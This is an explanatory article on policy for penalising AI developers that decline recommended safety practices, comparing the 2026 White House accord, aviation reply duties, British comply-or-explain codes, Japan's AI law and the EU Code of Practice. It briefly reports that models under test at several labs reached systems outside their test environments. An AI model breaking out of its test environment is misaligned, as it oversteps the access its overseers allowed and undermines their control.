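# Penalties for AI developers that decline recommended safety practices

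## What it means to decline a recommended safety practice

Governments, standards bodies and expert panels recommend practices to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, such as letting outsiders check a company's safety work or testing a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. No law by itself requires these practices. A developer declines one by openly not adopting it. A regulator can discourage this with a penalty, which may be as light as a duty to explain the refusal publicly. Other possible penalties are a fine, the loss of government contracts, a weaker defence in court, more expensive insurance or a block on the release of a model.

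In the United States, declining the best-known recommendations has no such consequence. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is under 400 words long. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day. The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four commitments. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other computer systems. Second,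 an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should make a separate assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive all the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The clause on break-ins was a response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models being tested had reached systems outside the test environment.

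Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in reports from December) signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch at which the others agreed the text, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

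The accord had no deadlines for two months, until the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards in place for its controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

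A company that misses these deadlines faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair in one respect, because from 1 January anyone can ask whether a given company has hired its auditor. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by the AFP news agency for the New Vision article, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation were growing.

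### Four responses to a recommendation

Developers can respond to a recommendation in at least four ways, so a regulator would have to specify which response it wanted to penalise. Microsoft's missing signature, for example, would be very different from a missed deadline at one of the six signatories.

A developer can decline to sign a commitment. Microsoft and Amazon made no promise in September, so they cannot be accused of breaking one. But a missing signature is weak evidence about what a company does, since a developer can hire auditors without signing or sign without hiring them. A penalty for not signing could therefore punish a careful company and miss a careless one.

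A developer can also sign a commitment and then break it. Existing law is more useful here than against an open refusal, since the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their own practices. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when listing the agencies that would deal with bad actors. But if a regulator punishes only broken promises, the safest course for a company is never to promise. Raising the punishment for breach makes this worse, unless refusing to sign also has consequences.

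The third response is an equivalent alternative, a different measure that the developer says achieves the same safety result. Suppose a company refuses to hire an audit firm but gives outside researchers permanent access to its models and lets them publish what they find. It has technically declined an audit, but it may have served the purpose of an audit better than companies that complied. Someone with technical skill has to judge whether it has. How often this question comes up depends partly on how the recommendation is worded. The company could probably claim to have followed the accord, which uses the broad phrase "auditor or evaluator", but the same conduct would count as refusing a recommendation to hire an accredited audit firm.

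Finally, a developer can sign in part, as xAI did in 2025 when it accepted only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A partial signature is candid and gives a regulator more information than a flat refusal. It also lets a company take credit for signing while skipping the commitments it would find most burdensome. A regulator can address this by attaching penalties to individual commitments rather than to the whole document.

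*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly the same responses as those above, but has implementation that outsiders cannot see or verify in place of equivalent alternatives. This is less a separate response than a reason the others are hard to tell apart. A company that publishes nothing about how it guards its models may be keeping its promise, breaking it, or doing something else that works just as well.

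### Who makes recommendations, and what they recommend

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers and advises on how to test them. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, so its recommendations have some legal backing. Committees at standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical standards, which companies may ignore until a law or a customer's contract refers to them.

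Groups of governments make recommendations too. The G7 has a code of conduct for AI developers, and companies made frontier safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, went further and called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not sign that declaration, New Vision reports.

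Safety recommendations also come from the industry itself. According to the accounts that Stan collects, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the September accord and circulated the draft, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that same month, which would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

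When developers can be penalized for declining recommended terms, it matters who wrote them. A government that fined Amazon for declining terms Meta had drafted would be imposing one competitor's preferences on another. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Voluntary terms carry less of this risk because rivals are free to reject them.

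These bodies repeatedly recommend the same few practices. The outside audit, a check of a company's safety measures by people who do not work for it, has the nearest deadline. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes the accord on this point, asking "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring them. The question is still a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one if no outside body sets the qualifications.

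Testing before release means looking for dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Governments may also do some of the testing. A US framework of June 2026 sets up a voluntary 30-day review by national security agencies of the models most capable of cyberattacks, but it gives the agencies no power to stop a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

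Security for model weights is meant to prevent theft. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Developers restrict which employees can access the weights and watch for insiders who might leak them.

Incident reporting means telling the authorities when a model has done something dangerous, as in the break-ins of 2026. In October the White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) opens with this statement.

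The last common practice is publishing a safety framework, which is a developer's plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. In a good framework, the developer states in advance which abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

Outsiders can check some of these practices far more easily than others. Anyone can look on a company's website for a safety framework, but outsiders can see almost nothing of how the company secures its model weights, and publishing a detailed description of those defences would help thieves. A penalty that depends on public evidence will therefore be easier to apply to some practices than to others. The best study of voluntary commitments so far had the same difficulty.

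### The promises of 2023

The September accord had a predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody had the job of monitoring whether companies kept them.

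Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 judgements in total. They drew two to seven indicators from the text of each commitment and kept the original wording to avoid adding demands of their own. The commitment on weight security became three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, and counted only what they could find from before the end of 2024.

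The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13% (four points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Two of those members, Microsoft and Amazon, were therefore among the better performers of 2023 and 2024 on this measure, and they were also the two companies that left the White House lunch in 2026 without signing. This is a further reason not to treat a signature as a proxy for conduct.

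Weight security was by far the weakest area, with an average score of 17%. The 16 companies were scored on three indicators each, and together they earned about eight of the 48 available points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. The other eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the new accord.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the eleven zeros do not establish that eleven companies broke their promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and the researchers acknowledge that a company might keep quiet about its weights for security reasons. Several of the 16 companies also do little model development and had few weights to protect. The researchers consider this a flaw in the commitments, because the White House asked companies in quite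 different businesses to agree to the same text.

The scores do show that when a government collects promises without asking for evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept them, even after searching hundreds of documents. They also show that visible follow-through varies greatly among signatories. Both findings are reasons not to rely on promises alone.

The study cannot show whether a penalty would have worked better. All 16 companies had signed and none faced a penalty, so there is no comparison group of companies that did. The study also has no measurements from before the promises. The members of the Frontier Model Forum may have scored well because of their promises, because they already had large safety teams, or because they publish more about everything. The researchers recognize this problem and recommend that signatories report how their conduct changed from what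 it would otherwise have been. Measuring the effect of a penalty requires cases in which some firms faced one and similar firms did not, or in which a penalty was introduced partway through. Most such cases are outside AI, in older industries.

### The steps that a penalty needs

A working penalty scheme has six steps, and each depends on those before it. The consequence is only one of them, so adding a fine to the September accord would not make it a working scheme.

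1. A recommendation, in terms precise enough for a company to know whether it has followed them.
2. A named addressee, so that no developer can claim the advice was meant for someone else.
3. A response by a fixed date. The developer adopts the practice, declines it, adopts part of it or proposes an alternative, and silence counts as declining.
4. A judgement on alternatives, from someone who understands the technology and does not work for the developer.
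5. A consequence for a developer that declines and has no adequate alternative.
6. An appeal to someone other than the official who imposed the consequence.

The accord is weak from the first step of this sequence. It calls for "robust internal controls", which leaves much room to argue about what counts as robust, and a company facing a large fine would take advantage of that. Wang and colleagues found the same vagueness in the 2023 commitments, and they recommend first that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show completion. The accord clearly addresses its six signatories, but it doesn't require Microsoft or Amazon even to say why they stayed out. A signatory's auditor and board committee could in principle judge an alternative to a recommended practice, but the company selects the auditor, and the committee is part of the company's own board. Musk described the arrangement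 as "grading each other's homework".

Judging alternatives is probably the hardest step to set up for AI. The people who know most about whether a substitute measure is effective tend to work for the developer proposing it. A regulator without comparable expertise can either accept the developer's claims, which lets developers decline without consequence, or insist on the exact practice recommended, which makes the recommendation binding without legislation.

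Appeals matter because officials can misjudge a developer's alternative to a recommended practice, or use a penalty to punish a company for its politics or to favour a competitor. An appeal's speed matters as much as its independence, because frontier models go out of date within months. A developer that wins after a year may regain the right to sell a model that is no longer in demand.

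## Making developers explain a refusal: lessons from aviation, workplaces and company boards

The mildest penalty for declining a recommended practice is having to justify the refusal. The developer can still refuse, and the only burden is the effort of explaining and perhaps some embarrassment. Older rules in other fields impose similar requirements, some stricter than others. American transport officials must respond in writing to accident investigators' recommendations. British listed companies must explain departures from a code on how to run a board. British employers who ignore an official safety code may have to prove in court that they kept people safe by other means.

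### Accident investigators and the duty to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. Under section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must reply formally to each recommendation within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board publishes both the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. The Secretary also reports to Congress each year on recommendations about airline operations, including the past year's refusals and the reasons for any missed deadlines.

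This duty falls on a government department. The Board also sends recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and trade associations, but section 1135 does not require them to reply. In 1993 it asked the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association to warn members against strapping two people into one seatbelt. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), the Board closed the matter in 1998 with the label "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". Aviation is therefore an imperfect precedent for AI, where the firm would have to answer. A private developer could also challenge such a duty as compelled speech, which a government department could not do.

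Recommendation A-95-51 is an example of what the duty to reply can achieve. In July 1994 a USAir jet crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 37 of the 57 people aboard. One was a nine-month-old girl. Her mother had her on her lap, as the rules allowed for children under two, and could not keep hold of her. In 1995 the Board recommended a rule that every infant travel in a suitable restraint. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the department that regulates flying, proposed an education campaign instead, arguing that parents who had to buy an extra ticket would sometimes drive, which is more dangerous.

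The NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004) records how the Board graded the FAA's replies over nine years. The Board marked the first reply unacceptable in October 1995. It raised the grade in June 1999, after the FAA started work on a rule, and lowered it in August 2004, after the FAA dropped the rule. The Board also kept the subject on its "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements from 1999 to 2006. In November 2006 it closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action", observing that neither agency had convinced the other. When the Board repeated the request in 2010, its vice chairman, Christopher Hart, dissented, calling the repeat "a futile effort".

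The FAA's explanation was unusually good. In *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), the FAA estimated that an extra ticket would raise the cost of an average family's trip by 45%. It assumed that a third of families would then drive instead on trips under 500 miles, with smaller shares doing so on longer trips. Over ten years this would add 6.4 billion vehicle miles. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, 72 more people would die on the roads, while the restraints would save perhaps one infant.

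Anyone can check this reasoning and see that its weakest point is the share of families who would drive, which the FAA assumed and admitted that nobody had established well. The Board challenged the assumption in 2004 with an analysis of 25 years of shifts from air to road travel, which found no clearly defined relationship with road accidents or injuries. But the FAA's conclusion does not need a high share. If only 1% of the families switched, with the same mix of distances, the FAA's other numbers would still imply about five extra deaths over ten years. The refusal may well have been right, and a fine would have punished a decision that possibly saved lives. This is a strong reason to ask for an explanation before imposing anything heavier.

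Most NTSB recommendations are accepted. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with little change in between. Because the rates are so steady, they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. For 2025 alone, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable ones, so 88% were acceptable.

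That is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it is poor evidence that a duty to reply works, because the published rates combine the department, which must reply, with companies, which need not. De Havilland Canada, for example, had no duty to reply but rewrote its maintenance manual on the Board's advice after a 2022 seaplane crash killed ten people. The Board also does the grading itself and gives a revised manual as much weight as a national equipment rule.

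The minority of recommendations that are refused can include the most important ones. The Board has recommended requiring ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, 17 times since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The FAA still did not require it throughout the fleet when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, told senators in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2026) that the equipment would have warned the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before the collision.

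Homendy was arguing for the Board's own advice, and the Board made 50 recommendations after this collision, so the lack of ADS-B In was only one of many gaps. Another figure she gave is harder to discount. After a 2009 crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, the Board sent the FAA 25 recommendations and eventually closed ten of them, or 40%, after judging the FAA's response unacceptable. That is about twice the usual share.

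Congress has sometimes forced the FAA to adopt safety measures it had resisted. The NTSB first called for a collision avoidance system in 1969, and by Homendy's account it took two decades and a congressional mandate to get one. Congress ordered longer cockpit voice recordings in 2024, and the FAA issued the rule in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). Legislators can step in more easily when refusals are on the public record, but they may still not act. Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (July 2026) that Congress had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill on the Washington collision.

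### Company boards and the empty explanation

In Britain the duty to explain falls on listed companies. The Combined Code, introduced in 1998, told them how to organise their boards. A company had to follow each provision or state publicly why it did not, an approach known as "comply or explain". No regulator ruled on the explanations. Shareholders were supposed to read them and press the company if its reasons were poor.

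Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, tested whether this worked, using data from December 1998 to June 2004 on 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms. They used annual reports to check compliance with eight provisions, such as a one-year limit on directors' notice periods. This produced 10,288 observations, each covering one company, one year and one provision. The companies complied in 8,712 of them, or 84.7%.

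The researchers then sorted the 1,576 departures by how well they were explained. They called an explanation specific if it contained facts about the company's own situation that a reader could verify. BBA, for instance, had not named a senior independent director because three outside directors had joined within the year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters declined the same provision, saying such an appointment was "unnecessary at present", which any company could have written. The researchers did not ask whether a specific reason was also sound, so their test was lenient.

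Even so, few explanations passed. In about 17% of the departures, the company gave no reason, although the code required one. For most provisions, roughly two in ten departures had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. Companies rarely improved a bad explanation and tended to repeat it each year until they complied.

The code did better at raising compliance. The average rate per provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4% over the period. The share of companies with notice periods of a year or less rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director from 57% to 92%. An earlier code had weaker recommendations or none in these areas, which suggests that the new code had some effect. But these areas also had the most room to rise, and the study has no comparison group of similar companies outside the code. Pressure on boards was also growing anyway after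 Enron collapsed in 2001.

Higher compliance is not always an improvement. Arcot and colleagues worried that investors were pushing companies to comply even where a departure would have suited them better. An AI developer under similar pressure might hire the cheapest auditor available and drop a more demanding arrangement of its own, because it would not have to explain using an auditor.

Shareholders were poor judges of the explanations. The supermarket chain Morrison ignored six of the eight provisions, giving weak reasons or none, and investors apparently did not mind while profits were good. They demanded changes after its first profit warning, in July 2004, and by September 2005 Morrison had five outside directors. Arcot and colleagues also found that shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12% a year more than shares in those that gave general reasons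 or none, after adjusting for size and the ratio of book value to market value. They concluded that investors were overlooking useful information. A gap that large is suspicious, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

If investors neglect explanations that bear on their own money, they are unlikely to study a developer's reasons for refusing a safety audit. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Under a comply-or-explain duty for AI, the explanations therefore need a reader with a different motive, probably a public body.

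The British problem did not disappear with experience. In 2014, 94% of companies met all, or all but one or two, of the successor code's provisions. Yet Hinks (2015) reports in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* that the regulator was planning to scrutinise companies' explanations.

### Safety codes that shift the burden of proof

British workplace law gives an employer a much stronger reason to explain properly. Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, can approve codes of practice that give practical guidance on meeting a legal duty. It must consult other public bodies, get a minister's consent and issue a notice identifying the duties the code covers. It may also approve a code that someone else wrote, or only part of one, so an industry can draft the text but the regulator decides what to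 approve.

Under Section 17, an employer does not commit an offence just by departing from an approved code. But the employer can be prosecuted for breaching a duty that the code covers. If prosecutors prove that the employer did not follow a relevant provision, the court must treat the point at issue as proved unless it is satisfied that the employer met the duty in some other way. This reverses the burden of proof on that point, because prosecutors normally have to prove every element of an offence.

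In an imaginary warehouse, forklifts and people on foot share an aisle. A regulation requires the employer to keep them safely apart, and an approved code advises a fixed barrier. The employer has only painted a yellow line. An inspector notices, and the case goes to court.

The code spares prosecutors from having to show that a painted line was unsafe in that aisle, which would probably involve expert witnesses on both sides. They need to prove only that the code covered this duty at the time and that there was no barrier. The employer must then satisfy the court that people were safe anyway. Records showing that every truck stops automatically when a worker comes within five metres might succeed. A statement that the drivers are experienced would almost certainly fail, whereas a company board that gave such an empty explanation would have faced no penalty.

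The code would matter less in a prosecution under the Act's broadest duties. Sections 2 and 3 cover an employer's general duties to workers and the public, and Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability* describes a ruling that prosecutors under these sections need to prove only a risk of injury. When prosecutors have so little to prove, shifting the burden adds little. It is also hard to tell whether the reversed burden made workplaces safer, because Parliament created it together with those general duties and a new regulator.

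An equivalent for AI would need a legal duty behind it, since section 17 applies only when someone is accused of breaking one. A legislature could require developers to take reasonable steps to stop their models from enabling large cyberattacks, and a regulator could then approve a code recommending an annual outside audit. A developer that declined the audit would have to show by other means that its steps were reasonable, much as developers outside the EU's Code of Practice must show that they comply with the AI Act. This approach suits audits quite well, because a developer that has refused outside checks has less independent evidence to offer.

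The main drawback is that a court considers the alternative only once a prosecutor has brought a case, which for AI may be after the harm has occurred. Section 17 also applies only to criminal proceedings, whereas civil courts may consult industry custom.

### Publicity as the penalty in Japan

A government can also name a company and leave the public to react. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 comes close to this approach. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures. The Act has no penalties, but article 16 lets the government issue guidance and advice to a business that fails to meet its obligations. The government may also publish relevant information. Article 16 also covers the investigation and analysis of risk cases, according to the Japanese law firm Ohebashi (2025). The International Bar Association's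 *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* says that the Act creates no enforceable duties and that Japanese administrators often prefer guidance to punishment.

In January 2026 the government came close to using article 16 after people used Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's platform X, to make fake sexual images of real people. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that Japan publicly asked X to fix the problem and report its plan, and would consider guidance based on the AI law if nothing improved. *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) called this Japan's sternest warning yet. Ministers could have made the same public request without the law.

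The episode reveals little about whether naming works. Several other governments were investigating X at the time, so Japan could not have claimed sole credit for any improvement. X's offence was also a harmful product, which gives the public much more to be angry about than a company's refusal of a technical recommendation such as an audit. The government seems to regard the system as unfinished, since it committed in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) to review systems and operations under the Act.

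Japan has since tried comply or explain directly on AI developers. On 25 August 2026 the government adopted a code on transparency and intellectual property for generative AI. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reports that the code is not legally binding, and that businesses accepting all or part of it will notify the government and publish details of their training data. Because acceptance is voluntary, a developer can ignore the whole code without explaining why, which British listed companies could not do.

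The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (English translation) commits officials to listing the businesses that accept it and linking to their statements. Officials will not review those statements or answer outsiders' questions about them. The code also discourages people from immediately criticising a business just because it has withheld some items, which is a strange request in a scheme that depends on public opinion. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), an industry group, commented on the draft that the standards for an acceptable reason were unclear.

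### A draft duty for outside audits

A duty to explain could apply to an outside audit of a frontier developer's safety measures. The draft below uses the 90-day deadline from American aviation and the British study's test that reasons be specific and verifiable. It assumes a public body with technical staff, such as CAISI in the United States, and a law giving that body the necessary powers.

1. The regulator recommends that each frontier developer hire a qualified outside auditor every year. It specifies what the auditor must be able to examine, including unreleased models, test results and the security of model weights.
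2. Each developer replies within 90 days. It adopts the recommendation with a date, adopts part of it, proposes an equivalent alternative or refuses. The regulator records silence as a refusal.
3. A developer that does not fully adopt the recommendation identifies the parts it declines, the facts about its own situation that justify this, what it does instead and how an outsider could check.
4. The regulator publishes the reply. The developer may put trade secrets and security details in a confidential annex, but must describe publicly what kind of information it has withheld.
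5. The regulator grades the reply within 60 days and publishes its reasons. A developer that disagrees can appeal to a panel that had no part in the grading.
6. The developer renews any refusal each year with current evidence, and the regulator reports all refusals to the legislature.

Suppose one developer replies that its internal teams already meet the highest standards and that it sees no need for an audit for now. The regulator can reject this without any technical knowledge, because any company could say the same. A second developer offers outside researchers in place of an auditor, as in the earlier example, and names four of them. It adds that they cannot inspect the security of its model weights, so it will hire a specialist firm to do that by March. The regulator can assess this reply, and could accept the researchers in place of an auditor for the models while holding the developer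 to its March date for security.

In aviation, the NTSB already uses grades of this kind. One is for an acceptable alternative to what it recommended. Another, "Reconsidered", can apply when a recipient convinces the Board that the recommendation would not work or would cause other problems. An AI regulator would need both grades, since its recommendations will sometimes be wrong.

### Where the duty would break

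The most predictable failure is that developers will give empty explanations. The draft makes these easier to reject, and there are few enough frontier developers for officials to read every reply, which no shareholder with hundreds of holdings would do. But a bad grade still brings only bad publicity. A developer whose customers and investors don't care could get the same grade every year, as Morrison in effect did until its profits fell. The regulator could give a bad grade legal consequences by borrowing from section 17, so that a developer with an unacceptable explanation would have to prove in any later prosecution that it had met its safety duties.

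Citing trade secrets is a more respectable way to avoid answering. The Japanese code exempts them, along with information on safety and security. *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, a set of sample disclosures from the Cabinet Office, shows how a business might explain a gap. The imaginary business has licensed a model from another company but will not name that company, because of a confidentiality agreement and because the matter is central to its business. The explanation could be true, but no reader could check it, and other companies can copy the wording of an official example.

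A confidential annex solves part of this problem, since the regulator can read what the public cannot. It also weakens publicity as a penalty, because outsiders must trust the regulator's grade. Secrecy is a better reason for withholding parts of an auditor's report than for refusing the audit. Companies routinely show confidential material to outside accountants and lawyers who have agreed not to disclose it. A developer might reasonably refuse to let an auditor copy its weights, but it could let the auditor inspect its defences on the developer's premises. The regulator should therefore ask a developer that cites secrecy why restricted access would not be enough.

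Nobody is an obvious choice to judge the alternatives developers propose, either. Shareholders showed little interest in the task, and Japan's Cabinet Office has ruled it out for its own code. Auditors have the knowledge, but they would profit from rejecting every alternative to an audit. Former employees of the developers know the technology, but they may hope to work there again. A regulator would probably need its own permanent technical staff, paid well enough to stay and barred from judging recent employers.

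Expert staff would not settle every dispute. The NTSB and the FAA both had specialists, data and more than a decade to argue about infants on laps, and neither persuaded the other. They disagreed over how many families would drive instead of fly, which researchers could at least study. AI developers and regulators will often disagree about whether a set of tests would have revealed a dangerous ability that nobody has yet seen. If a developer fully explains its refusal and the regulator still thinks it is wrong, a duty to explain leaves the decision with the developer.

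## The EU Code of Practice: what happens to developers that do not sign

In the European Union, a developer that declines the recommended practices must still obey the AI Act, a binding law that covers the same subjects. The recommendations are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and signing it is voluntary. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties under the Act, whether or not they signed the code.

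### Binding duties and a voluntary way to meet them

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control among these risks.

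These articles mostly set goals and leave the methods open. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, for instance, but does not list controls. The code describes methods in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers whose models have systemic risk. A start-up whose model does not have systemic risk is therefore not declining practices meant for it when it leaves that chapter out.

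The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate, so a signatory can show compliance by following it. The Act also lets developers of systemic-risk models comply without signing. Under Article 55(2), reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A developer could also follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies, once a suitable one exists. That would give it stronger protection than the code does, because the Act would presume that it complied.

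Unlike a British court, the AI Office can examine a developer's alternative to the code without waiting for a prosecution. Nor could developers have avoided common rules by refusing as a group. Under recital 117 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, the Commission could have written such rules itself if no adequate code had been ready in time.

### What a refusal changes in practice

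According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which compares the developer's own measures with those in the code.

Suppose a developer rejects the safety chapter and protects its model weights with a system of its own design. To write its gap analysis, it would have to study the code as closely as the signatories do, noting for each security measure whether it does the same thing, something different or nothing. For anything it does differently, it would need evidence, such as a test in which hired attackers failed to copy the weights. If it skips a measure, it would have to argue that Article 55 does not require it.

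The Commission warns that developers that do not sign the code may get more requests throughout each model's life, both for information and for access to the model so that officials can evaluate it. It explains that the AI Office will know less about how these developers comply and will need more detail, for example about later modifications to a model. With signatories, the Commission plans to concentrate on whether they are following the code.

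The Commission's AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, because the code appeared only about three weeks before the Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025. This gave signatories no extra protection from fines in the first year, since the Commission could not fine non-signatories either until its power to fine began in August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes this delay.

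Signatories may have gained more from the support they are offered. In a Commission text copied in SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the AI Office promises to support compliance by developers, "especially Code of Practice signatories". Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

The *General FAQ* gives no end date for the good-faith treatment, but the excuse of having had too little time gets weaker every month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, treats August 2026 as the end of the grace period. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

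Signing can also affect the size of a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the text in force at the end of July 2026. The maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently did one of four things:

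- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a formal request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to take a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

Article 101 of the AI Act does not list refusing to sign the code as a ground for a fine. Breaking a commitment in the code is not a ground either, unless the same conduct also infringes the Act. However, when the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer has made under a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these should lower or raise the fine. A signatory would presumably argue that its commitments show good intentions, and the Commission could reply that the company ignored a standard it had publicly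 accepted. A non-signatory has no such commitments to cite, but it can still offer some after the Commission opens a case, and the Commission must take those into account too.

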